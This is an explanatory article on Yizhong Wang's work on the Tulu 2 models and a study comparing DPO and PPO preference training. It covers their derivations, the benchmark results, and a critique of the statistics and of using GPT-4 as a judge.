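# Yizhong Wang's work on Tulu 2 and the comparison of DPO and PPO

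## Wang's part in the work, and how DPO and PPO learn from preferences

Yizhong Wang is a computer scientist who studies how to train large language models and what data to train them on. In 2023 and 2024, Wang and Hamish Ivison, with colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, and at the University of Washington, published two studies of preference training. This is a late stage of training, after a model has learned from a large amount of text and can follow instructions. Developers train the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 3 all went through some version of this step, but developers vary widely in the data and algorithms they use for it, so it is hard to tell which choices make it work.

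In *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), Ivison, Wang and colleagues released Tulu 2, a family of models built on Meta's Llama 2, and tried direct preference optimization (DPO), then a new method, on models with up to 70 billion parameters. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues compared DPO with the older proximal policy optimization (PPO), and also varied the preference data, the model that scores answers during PPO, and the prompts that PPO uses.

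### Wang's role and reasons for openness

Wang and Ivison share first authorship of the Tulu 2 paper, and Wang's curriculum vitae, *Yizhong Wang* (2024), marks them as equal contributors. On the 2024 paper, Ivison is first author and Wang second, with no mark of equal contribution. In a research statement, *Building the Data Foundation for Open and Sustainable AI Development*, Wang claims to have "initiated and co-led" the Tulu series as a whole. Wang led the first version, which Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) used in *How Far Can Camels Go?* to compare open instruction datasets. Wang then co-led Tulu 2 and Tulu 2.5, the suite that came with the 2024 paper. Wang had mentored Ivison at Ai2 from April 2022. The findings belong to the teams, and these sources don't show who ran which experiment.

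Wang earned a doctorate at the University of Washington after degrees from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Peking University. The University of Texas at Austin lists Wang as an assistant professor of computer science, though its undated profile, *Yizhong Wang*, still includes the word "incoming".

In the research statement, Wang explains the reasons for working in the open. For-profit companies build most foundation models (large models that serve many uses), and in Wang's view they have little incentive to examine their products scientifically in public. Wang argues that because closed models are hard to understand from outside, researchers, policymakers and the public struggle to assess how well they work, how safe they are, and what they mean for privacy and the law. Wang also considers openness necessary for innovation, collaboration and accountability. Wang pays particular attention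 to data, calling current practices opaque, unprincipled and costly. The statement describes data as foundational to the "development, understanding, and oversight of AI", and says better data can help to achieve safety and clear licensing, among other goals. Wang's homepage from the doctoral years, *Yizhong Wang*, similarly describes data as an "auditable" ground for collaboration between people and AI.

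### From pretraining to preferences

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. This gives it broad knowledge but no settled way of using it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers.

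Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and in both Tulu papers it has two parts. The first is supervised finetuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers to instructions. The second is preference training, which starts from the SFT model. One reason for adding it is that people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

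Each entry in a preference dataset consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. Either people or other language models may write and rank the answers. Some datasets come from public forums, where a highly upvoted comment counts as chosen and a less popular one as rejected.

PPO and DPO both interpret these pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

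$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. PPO needs these scores explicitly, so developers first train a reward model $R$. This is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number where the next-token probabilities would have been. Its training minimizes the pairwise loss

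$$L_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the recorded preference. The loss for a pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.693, when the reward model cannot tell the two answers apart, and it shrinks toward zero as the chosen answer's lead grows. Only the difference enters the formula. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a given prompt therefore changes nothing, a looseness that DPO later exploits.

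### PPO: learning from fresh answers

The policy is the language model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The aim is a high reward without too much drift:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

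The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and because a policy trained without the penalty can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

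Because text consists of discrete tokens, ordinary gradient methods cannot follow the reward back through the act of choosing words, and the usual remedy is reinforcement learning. PPO comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, who designed it for reinforcement learning in general. It alternates between collecting samples from the current policy and improving the policy on those samples. In the implementation that Ivison and colleagues (2024) describe, one round goes like this:

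1. The policy receives a batch of 64 prompts and writes one answer to each. These policy training prompts need no answers or rankings of their own.
2. The reward model gives each finished answer a score $r$, which counts as a reward for the last token. An answer cut off by the length limit gets a large negative number instead, such as −10.
3. Every token $y_t$ also incurs a KL penalty of $-\beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$, where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Summed over an answer, these penalties equal −β times the log-ratio inside the KL divergence.
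4. A value model $V$, usually of the same design as the reward model, estimates from each partial answer how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token is $A_t = G_t - V(x, y_{<t})$, where $G_t$ is the reward that actually arrived from that token onward. A positive advantage means that things went better than the estimate. In practice the team use a smoothed version, generalized advantage estimation.
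5. The update makes tokens with positive advantage more likely and tokens with negative advantage less likely, within limits. With $\nu_t$ as the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the policy wrote it, PPO maximizes the average of $\min\big(\nu_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\nu_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$. The team set ε to 0.2, so once a good token has become 20% more likely, pushing it further earns nothing. The value model learns alongside, by reducing the squared error of its estimates.

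The policy then generates new answers, and the cycle repeats. This process, called online training, is slow because generating the answers takes more than 95% of PPO's training time.

The PPO formula in the appendix of the 2024 paper has the reference policy in the denominator of the ratio, where standard PPO has the policy that generated the answer. With the standard ratio and the paper's default of one gradient step per batch, $\nu_t$ is exactly 1 at the update, so clipping has no effect. Clipping is useful when several updates reuse the same answers, but Ivison and colleagues (2024) found that going over a batch more than once destabilized training.

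### DPO: the same objective from stored pairs

DPO starts from the objective above and solves it on paper. For a given prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here the partition function $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective for that prompt can then be rewritten as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. Its probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. For example, suppose there are only two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 1 and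 0. The better answer's probability under $\pi^*$ is 73% with $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$.

Researchers knew this formula before DPO but had trouble using it, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

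The awkward term depends on the prompt and not on the answer. In the Bradley–Terry model only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt counts, so when the chosen answer's reward has the rejected one's subtracted from it, $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. Put what remains into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, and the result is the DPO loss:

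$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d_c - d_r)\big)\Big], \qquad d_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $d_c$ and $d_r$ are the differences between the policy's and the reference model's log-probabilities for the chosen and the rejected answer.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still presents the method through the same steps. DPO is an offline method: it trains on a fixed set of pairs and generates no new answers. It also needs no separate reward model or value model. In theory, it has the same optimum as reward-model training followed by perfect reinforcement learning, provided that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and there are enough data to determine the rewards. In practice, datasets are finite and training stops short of the optimum. If DPO and PPO produce different models from the same pairs,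 the difference must come from using stored rather than fresh answers, from how well a reward model scores answers outside its training data, or from the optimization itself.

Suppose, for example, that the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen by 2 since the start of training, making it about seven times as likely. The log-probability of the rejected answer has fallen by 3, to about a twentieth of its old probability. With β = 0.1, the margin inside σ is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. At the start, the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.693. Now σ(0.5) is about 0.622 and the loss is about 0.474. DPO weights each pair's gradient by σ of the negative margin, so this pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.378. Pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

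If the chosen answer's log-probability instead falls by 1 and the rejected one's falls by 6, the margin is again 0.5 and the loss again 0.474, but the chosen answer is only 37% as likely as before. The loss depends only on the margin, so it can improve while the model becomes less likely to produce the answer the annotator preferred. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and the pair doesn't indicate whether those are good. PPO has some protection because the policy will eventually generate such answers and the reward model will score them, but this helps only to the extent that the scores are right.

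β has a large effect on all these numbers. For their DPO runs Ivison and colleagues (2024) settled on 0.01, at which the changes in the example would give a margin of only 0.05 and a loss of about 0.668. The policy must move much further from the reference model to gain the same reduction in loss.

When DPO appeared in May 2023, its inventors had tried it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. That December, in Ai2's post *Camels in a changing climate*, Ivison (2023) listed DPO among the new methods that "have shown promise" and that Tulu 2 was meant to test.

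### The tests

Both papers judge their models by batteries of benchmarks, and much of the argument turns on which benchmark moved.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| MMLU | Factual knowledge, through multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects |
| GSM8k | Grade-school math word problems; the final number must be right |
| BBH (Big Bench Hard) | Reasoning, on a set of tasks that earlier language models found difficult |
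| TydiQA | Question answering in a range of very different languages |
| TruthfulQA | Share of answers both truthful and informative, on questions that invite common falsehoods |
| ToxiGen | Share of outputs that a classifier labels toxic, after prompts written to provoke hateful text; lower is better |
| XSTest | Whether a model refuses 200 unsafe prompts and still answers 250 safe ones, many of which look similar |
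| IFEval | Obedience to instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count |
| AlpacaEval 1 | How often a model acting as judge prefers the answer to one from an older OpenAI model |
| AlpacaEval 2 | The same idea with a stronger opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, and a correction for answer length |
| MT-Bench | Quality of two-turn conversations, on GPT-4's scale of 1 to 10 |

The 2024 paper adds two coding tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which run the model's programs against test cases. It leaves out TydiQA and MT-Bench.

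AlpacaEval and MT-Bench scores need careful interpretation because a GPT-4 model judges the answers in both. GPT-4 also scored the answers in UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 prompts that is central to the 2024 experiments. A model trained on GPT-4's preferences may do well on these benchmarks partly because it has learned to produce the kind of answers GPT-4 rates highly. Ivison and colleagues (2024) saw signs of this when they lowered the KL penalty in PPO, which raised AlpacaEval 2 scores but reduced GSM8k accuracy.

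## Tulu 2: the instruction data and DPO at 70 billion parameters

The first Tulu paper appeared in June 2023 and covered only supervised finetuning. Wang and colleagues trained Llama models on 12 instruction datasets, singly and in mixtures, and found that no dataset was best for every task. At 13 billion parameters, training on a dataset of step-by-step reasoning raised GSM8k accuracy from 14.5% to 40%, but the model won only 6% of AlpacaEval comparisons. Training on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations that users had shared online, gave 70.5% on AlpacaEval but only 27% on GSM8k. A mixture of seven datasets had the best average, though it came first on just two of the six tests. The team named the models trained on this mixture Tulu, after a hybrid camel.

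By November, Meta had released Llama 2 and newer instruction datasets were available. Tulu 2 used both, along with DPO, to train models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

### A smaller instruction mixture

The new training set, V2, has 326,154 examples, down from 490,445 in V1. Ivison and colleagues cut back some of the larger old datasets, dropped one that had done badly in earlier tests, and added newer ones, many of them written by GPT models.

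| Source | Examples | Content |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 114,046 | Users' conversations with chatbots |
| FLAN v2 | 50,000 | Standard language tasks rewritten as instructions |
| FLAN v2, reasoning part | 50,000 | Problems with step-by-step solutions |
| WizardLM Evol-Instruct (new) | 30,000 | Model-written instructions of growing complexity |
| Open-Orca (new) | 30,000 | FLAN tasks with GPT-4's explanations |
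| Code-Alpaca | 20,022 | Programming |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 20,000 | GPT-4's answers to instructions |
| Open Assistant 1 | 7,708 | The best-rated paths through human-written conversations |
| Science literature (new) | 7,544 | Questions, fact-checks and summaries based on papers |
| LIMA (new) | 1,030 | Carefully curated examples |
| Hardcoded (new) | 140 | Questions about the model itself, such as its name |

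A final filter removed examples that mention other systems, such as GPT-4 or Claude, because they would have contradicted the hardcoded answers. The team also raised the maximum length of a training example from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. The old limit would have cut off the ends of 63,900 examples, about a fifth of the mixture, while the new one cut off 20.

When both mixtures were used to train Llama 2, V2's average score over eight tests was higher than V1's by 13% at 7B, 9% at 13B and 1% at 70B in relative terms (the 7B average rose from 47.8 to 54.2). "Camels in a Changing Climate", the Tulu 2 paper, suggests that the quality of instruction data may matter less as models grow. But much of the pattern comes from one test, ToxiGen, where V2 cut the 7B model's toxic answers from 39.9% to 7.0%, while the 70B model trained on V1 already gave none. Without ToxiGen, the gains are about 5.5%, 5.8%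 and 1.6%, so V2 still helps the largest model least, but the decline from 7B to 13B disappears. The 7B gain may be smaller still, because the paper gives the 7B V2 model's TruthfulQA score as 50.2 in one table and 40.8 in two others.

V2 did worse than V1 on GSM8k and TydiQA at every size. Ivison and colleagues attribute the drop on GSM8k to V2's smaller share of step-by-step reasoning data, which includes GSM8k's own training problems.

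The team tried two variations at this stage. QLoRA, which saves memory by compressing the base model and training only small added matrices, scored well below full finetuning on AlpacaEval (56.1% against 73.9% at 7B, 78.6% against 86.6% at 70B), so the team did not use it for preference training. Code Tulu 2, which starts from a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on code, was far better at programming than Tulu 2 but scored about 15 points lower on AlpacaEval at both sizes that could be compared.

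### Zephyr's recipe, ten times larger

The best evidence for DPO in November 2023 came from a 7B model published a month earlier. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) finetuned Mistral 7B on model-written dialogues and then applied DPO. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, above the 6.86 of Llama 2 Chat 70B, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on a large amount of human feedback. They listed among their limitations the open question of whether the method would work on a model as large as Llama 2 70B. A sign of strong overfitting gave some reason for doubt. Zephyr already ranked almost every training pair correctly after one pass through the data, although its chat scores were best after three passes.

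Zephyr's preference data came from *UltraFeedback*. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built it by collecting 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets and drawing four models at random to answer each one, from a pool of 17 that ranged from small open models to GPT-4. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, seeing all four answers at once to keep the scores consistent. DPO needs pairs, so Tunstall and colleagues averaged each answer's four scores and took the best answer as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. They used a random answer instead of the worst one because it made the pairs more varied and the answers within them harder to tell apart. Averaging hides disagreements between the criteria. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) argues that when helpfulness and safety conflict, a single chosen-or-rejected label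 has to favor one of them.

Ivison and colleagues copied this recipe and used a filtered version of the same data:

- three passes through the pairs, 32 pairs per update
- a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, one-twentieth of the rate for supervised finetuning at 70B
- β = 0.1, ten times the value the team chose for DPO in the 2024 study

The 70B run took about seven days on a 512-core TPUv3, a cluster of Google's AI chips. The appendix lists 512 chips instead, which would be twice as many cores. In *Life after DPO* (2024), Lambert, a co-author of Tulu 2, described learning rates like the one used in this run as "weird" but by then standard.

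In December, Ivison wrote that the recipe had worked "straightaway". The paper calls the 70B model the first stable demonstration of DPO at that scale. The claim of stability is based on one successful model at each of three sizes, all trained with settings that nobody had tuned for Llama 2. In Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, Lambert wrote that the 70B model's AlpacaEval win rate rose by 5 points in the first pass and by another 4 in the second. The total gain was 8.5 points, so the third pass added little or nothing on that test.

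### What DPO changed

Each cell below shows the score after supervised finetuning, then the score after DPO. Codex-Eval is the team's name for HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Its score is the percentage of problems solved within ten attempts.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1 | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |
| MT-Bench | 6.30 → 6.27 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 7.49 → 7.89 |
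| MMLU | 50.4 → 50.7 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 67.3 → 67.8 |
| GSM8k | 34.0 → 34.5 | 46.0 → 49.5 | 73.0 → 71.5 |
| BBH | 48.5 → 45.5 | 49.5 → 49.4 | 68.4 → 66.0 |
| Codex-Eval | 36.9 → 40.0 | 49.0 → 48.9 | 68.5 → 68.9 |
| TydiQA | 46.4 → 44.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 35.8 |
| ToxiGen (lower is better) | 7.0 → 0.5 | 1.7 → 1.1 | 0.5 → 0.2 |
| Average of seven tests, without MT-Bench | 54.7 → 57.1 | 61.5 → 61.6 | 73.8 → 72.1 |
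| The same without TydiQA | 56.1 → 59.2 | 62.9 → 65.3 | 77.2 → 78.2 |

(The paper has 56.3 for the 7B average after DPO, but its own scores come to 57.1.)

DPO raised AlpacaEval scores by 11.2 points at 7B, 10.6 at 13B and 8.5 at 70B. The 13% average improvement in the paper's summary is the relative gain. The larger models gained fewer points partly because they had less room to improve. DPO removed 63% of the 70B model's losses on AlpacaEval, compared with 43% of the 7B model's. The 70B model's MT-Bench score was the highest of any open model at the time.

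On the seven-test average, however, DPO made the 70B model worse, and the version without DPO remained the best open model in the paper's comparison. The drop came from TydiQA. Without that test, the average rises by about one point, entirely because of AlpacaEval. On the other five tests, DPO lowered the 70B model's average by about half a point.

### Did other abilities survive?

Ivison and colleagues conclude that DPO "does not dramatically harm most other metrics". The table supports this for knowledge, reasoning and code, where scores changed slightly in both directions. Some of these changes could easily be noise. The GSM8k scores are all whole or half points, which fits a sample of 200 questions, so the 70B model's loss there would be three questions. MT-Bench's category scores look a little less favorable, since math and coding fell at all three sizes. The 7B model's math score went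 from 3.30 to 2.35, but each category contains only about 20 graded answers.

Finetuning greatly reduced the 70B model's multilingual performance. Llama 2 70B scored 62.6 on TydiQA before any finetuning, 53.6 after supervised finetuning and 35.8 after DPO. After DPO, it did worse than the 7B model. Wang and his co-authors note that both training sets are mostly English and that neither deliberately included other languages, so DPO probably pushed the model further from multilingual text. They suggest adding multilingual data at both stages, but did not test this.

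Longer answers may also explain part of the TydiQA losses. TydiQA supplies a passage that contains the answer and scores the model by word overlap with a reference, so extra words lower the score even when the answer is right. DPO lengthened the 7B model's AlpacaEval answers by 15%, the 13B model's by 37% and the 70B model's by 40%, and the TydiQA losses follow the same order. Similarly, in the first Tulu paper, the three datasets with the longest answers were among the four that left the 13B model with its lowest TydiQA scores. One of them was Open Assistant, which according to Lambert covers 35 languages. This evidence is not conclusive, because the AlpacaEval lengths may not carry over to TydiQA. Reading the TydiQA answers would show how many were wrong rather than just too long.

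Longer answers may also explain part of the gains on AlpacaEval. With DPO, the 70B model's answers grew from 1,011 to 1,414 on the benchmark's length measure, and GPT-4 is known to favor long answers. Rafailov and colleagues had found that, with a simple prompt, it chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. In the first Tulu paper, models' AlpacaEval win rates correlated strongly (0.96) with the number of different tokens in their answers. Length can't fully explain the win rates, since Zephyr's answers were nearly twice as long as those of Tulu 2 7B with DPO and won only slightly more often. GPT-4 also both scored the preference data and judged the results, which may have inflated the win rates too. Tunstall and colleagues named its use as a judge as the main limitation of their own study.

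LMSYS, a research group, added the 70B DPO model to Chatbot Arena, where visitors enter their own prompts and vote between two models' answers. Ivison reported that the model earned the same rating as GPT-3.5-turbo-0314, which was the highest rating of any open model there. On AlpacaEval, it had beaten that version of GPT-3.5 by 95.1% to 89.4%. The model therefore did well with human voters too, but its lead on AlpacaEval was exaggerated. Ivison gave no Arena rating for the model before DPO, so it is unclear how much of the improvement human voters would have noticed.

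TruthfulQA is missing from the DPO results because Cui and colleagues had put all of its prompts into UltraFeedback to teach truthfulness. They removed 48 overlaps after a check that covered AlpacaEval, but did not check most other benchmarks thoroughly and advised users to do so themselves. The Tulu team noticed the TruthfulQA prompts in the dataset and dropped the test from every comparison involving a model trained on UltraFeedback. Lambert, posting as natolambert on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, also warned in *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA* that the overlap probably gave models an unrealistic boost.

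The instruction data probably explains much of the low toxicity after DPO. Zephyr had nearly the same preference training but gave toxic answers to 64% of the ToxiGen prompts, compared with 0.5% for Tulu 2 7B with DPO. The two models also have different base models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Ai2 later repeated the procedure on a newer base model, Llama 3.1, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes. In Ai2's *Model Card for Llama 3.1 Tulu V2+DPO 70B*, DPO raises the average from 75.2 to 80.5 and GSM8k from 83.5 to 88.5, and leaves MMLU at 76.0. This is good evidence that the recipe's success did not depend on Llama 2, and that DPO need not weaken a large model's reasoning. However, the card includes no multilingual test, and the rise in TruthfulQA from 59.7 to 78.3 is hard to interpret because of the overlap.

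How DPO compared with PPO at this scale remained unknown. Rafailov and colleagues had tried both on a 6B model that summarized Reddit posts, and GPT-4 picked DPO's summaries over human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. At 70B, the closest comparison was with Xwin-LM, which Tunstall and colleagues list as a PPO model. It scored slightly higher than Tulu 2 on AlpacaEval (95.8 to 95.1) and lower on MT-Bench (7.53 to 7.89). But Xwin-LM's developers had published no paper and few details of its training, so nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the algorithm. Ivison and colleagues left a direct comparison with PPO to future work.

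## DPO against PPO on the same data, and the effect of the reward model

In 2024, Ivison and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, a comparison they had left open in their work on Tulu 2. They started every run from Tulu 2 13B after supervised finetuning and used the same labelled pairs for both methods. For PPO, they trained a 13B reward model on the pairs and took the policy training prompts from the same dataset.

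The five datasets were StackExchange (votes on a question-and-answer site), Chatbot Arena 2023 (votes by its visitors), HH-RLHF (human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness), and two synthetic sets, Nectar and UltraFeedback. The team cut the larger sets to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback, but Chatbot Arena had only 20,465.

DPO and PPO use the same preference labels here, but PPO also learns from new answers that the policy generates during training, and it uses a reward model and a value model. The experiment therefore compares two complete methods and can't show which part of PPO causes the difference in results.

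### Where PPO came out ahead

The eleven benchmarks fall into six skills, which count equally in the average. Tulu 2 13B scored 56.8 before preference training. The last four columns give PPO's score minus DPO's on the skills where the two differed most.

| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average | Difference | Coding | Safety | Reasoning | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 | +4.0 | +0.6 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
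| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −1.0 | −2.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 | −0.6 | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 | +6.6 | −0.7 | +5.4 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +1.1 | +2.2 |
| Mean | 57.7 | 58.4 | +0.7 | +2.9 | +2.3 | +1.3 | −2.5 |

PPO had a higher average than DPO on every dataset, but only its coding lead was consistent. Part of that lead exists because DPO, unlike PPO, lowered the coding score below the starting model's 45.1 on three datasets, with a low of 39.0 on Nectar.

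PPO's safety gain over DPO comes from Chatbot Arena alone. Training on its votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety score was on average 0.2 points lower than DPO's. Nectar accounts for most of PPO's reasoning gain and much of its loss in truthfulness.

The team noticed that PPO models were far more likely than DPO models to work through math problems step by step, even when the prompt contained no worked examples. This may explain some of the reasoning gains. PPO models also scored 3.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 on average, although overall instruction following hardly changed.

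### How firm is the 0.7-point lead?

The June 2024 preprint by Ivison and colleagues reports the mean lead without a significance test. The NeurIPS version adds that the lead is significant (p < 0.05, two-tailed paired t-test) but doesn't specify which scores the team paired.

The five averages are the likeliest choice. Their differences have a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.51, so

$$t = \frac{0.68}{0.51/\sqrt{5}} \approx 3.0$$

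With four degrees of freedom, that gives p of about 0.04. Pairing all 30 skill scores instead would give t of about 1.1 and p of about 0.28.

With only five pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 1.3 points, so the true lead could be trivial or almost twice the estimate. A sign test, which counts only wins and losses, gives p = 0.06 even for five wins out of five.

The team also ran each setup only once because of the cost. PPO on UltraFeedback averages 62.2 in the main results but 61.7 in an appendix table that lists the same setup. The difference, which the paper doesn't explain, hints at how much repeat runs might vary and is nearly as large as PPO's mean lead over DPO.

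All five comparisons start from the same model, so they can't show that PPO would win with another. The team checked this only once, using Llama 3 8B finetuned on the Tulu 2 mixture. DPO scored 64.1, PPO 64.9, and PPO with a 70B reward model 65.8. The paper's text mistakenly describes this as "DPO performing better than PPO", but its table has PPO ahead. PPO's 0.8-point lead came entirely from instruction following (56.0 against 50.4), and it was slightly behind on the other five skills together. PPO therefore won overall on Llama 3 as well, but the pattern across skills was different.

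### What the lead cost

At 13B, DPO on UltraFeedback took 9 hours. PPO took 3 days, plus about 10 hours to train the reward model first, or roughly nine times as long in total.

That time could instead be used to train DPO on more data. Three of the five datasets had more than 60,908 pairs, and the team had also run DPO on larger versions of them. DPO on the larger version beat PPO on the smaller one in all three cases: 57.8 to 57.3 on StackExchange, 58.1 to 57.9 on HH-RLHF and 59.2 to 58.7 on Nectar. At the speed of the UltraFeedback run, DPO on all 180,099 Nectar pairs would take about 27 hours, a third of the time for PPO. But this requires more labeled pairs, and UltraFeedback had no more to add. PPO's 1.2-point lead on that dataset is the best argument for spending the extra time.

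The team also tried to speed up PPO by generating answers to 512 prompts at a time instead of 64. Training time fell from 60 hours to 12, but the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost level with DPO's 61.0. At this setting, the policy has already changed by the time it trains on the later answers in a batch. Writing four answers to each prompt, in batches of 256 prompts, recovered half of the drop in score but took 32 hours.

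### Better reward models, similar policies

A better reward model should produce a better policy. Ivison and colleagues tested this using reward models with 13B and 70B parameters, trained either on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of about 260,000 preference pairs from six datasets.

The team evaluated each reward model in three ways. They used RewardBench to test whether it gave the better of two answers the higher score. In best-of-16, the SFT model wrote 16 answers, the reward model picked one, and the team scored that answer on the benchmarks. They also used each reward model to train a 13B policy with PPO on UltraFeedback prompts.

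| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | GSM8k after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The 13B reward model trained on the mixture beat the 13B UltraFeedback reward model by 18.8 points on RewardBench, yet the policy trained with it scored 0.6 points lower. Safety may explain part of this, because the mixture raised the reward model's RewardBench safety score from 52.2, barely better than guessing, to 85.9, but the policy already scored 91.8 on safety before PPO and had little room to improve. The choice of prompts may matter too. UltraFeedback makes up less than a quarter of the mixture, so the extra data may not have helped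 the reward model score answers to UltraFeedback prompts.

The 70B UltraFeedback reward model produced the best policy. It raised the GSM8k score from 53 to 58 but the average score only from 62.2 to 62.8, and GSM8k alone accounts for about 0.4 of that 0.6-point gain. If the GSM8k sample was again 200 questions, the five-point gain there amounts to ten more correct answers.

Reward models that were good at selecting correct answers did not necessarily train policies to produce them. When the 70B mixture model chose among 16 answers, GSM8k accuracy was 67.5%, but the policy trained on its scores reached only 51.5%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first allows 16 attempts at every question.

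Other researchers have found the same problem with reward-model benchmarks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder test with mostly unpublished human prompts and one right answer among four. Its scores correlate strongly with best-of-N results, but they call the benchmark only a "helpful signal" for PPO. They also found that PPO could do much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages, so the top-scoring reward model may be a poor choice. But lineage can't explain the Tulu results, because all four reward models started from Tulu 2.

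### β and training for too long

With the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, lowering β, which weakens the KL penalty, caused large drops in the average score. The 70B reward model was more robust and did best at a lower β, so the team used 0.05 for the 13B reward models and 0.0325 for the 70B ones. They cite earlier findings that larger reward models are harder to over-optimize, meaning that a policy is slower to learn to produce answers that score well without being good.

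Longer training also gives the policy more chances to find such answers. When the team continued their best PPO run for three passes through the prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising. The IFEval score peaked about halfway through the first pass and the GSM8k score at the end of it, and both then fell.

The likely reason is that GPT-4 both labelled UltraFeedback and judges AlpacaEval 2, and a style that GPT-4 rates highly does not raise scores on GSM8k or IFEval. Three or more training passes would have looked best on AlpacaEval 2 alone. The team stopped at one pass and warned against relying only on benchmarks that use a language model as judge.

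### Is it PPO, or the fresh answers?

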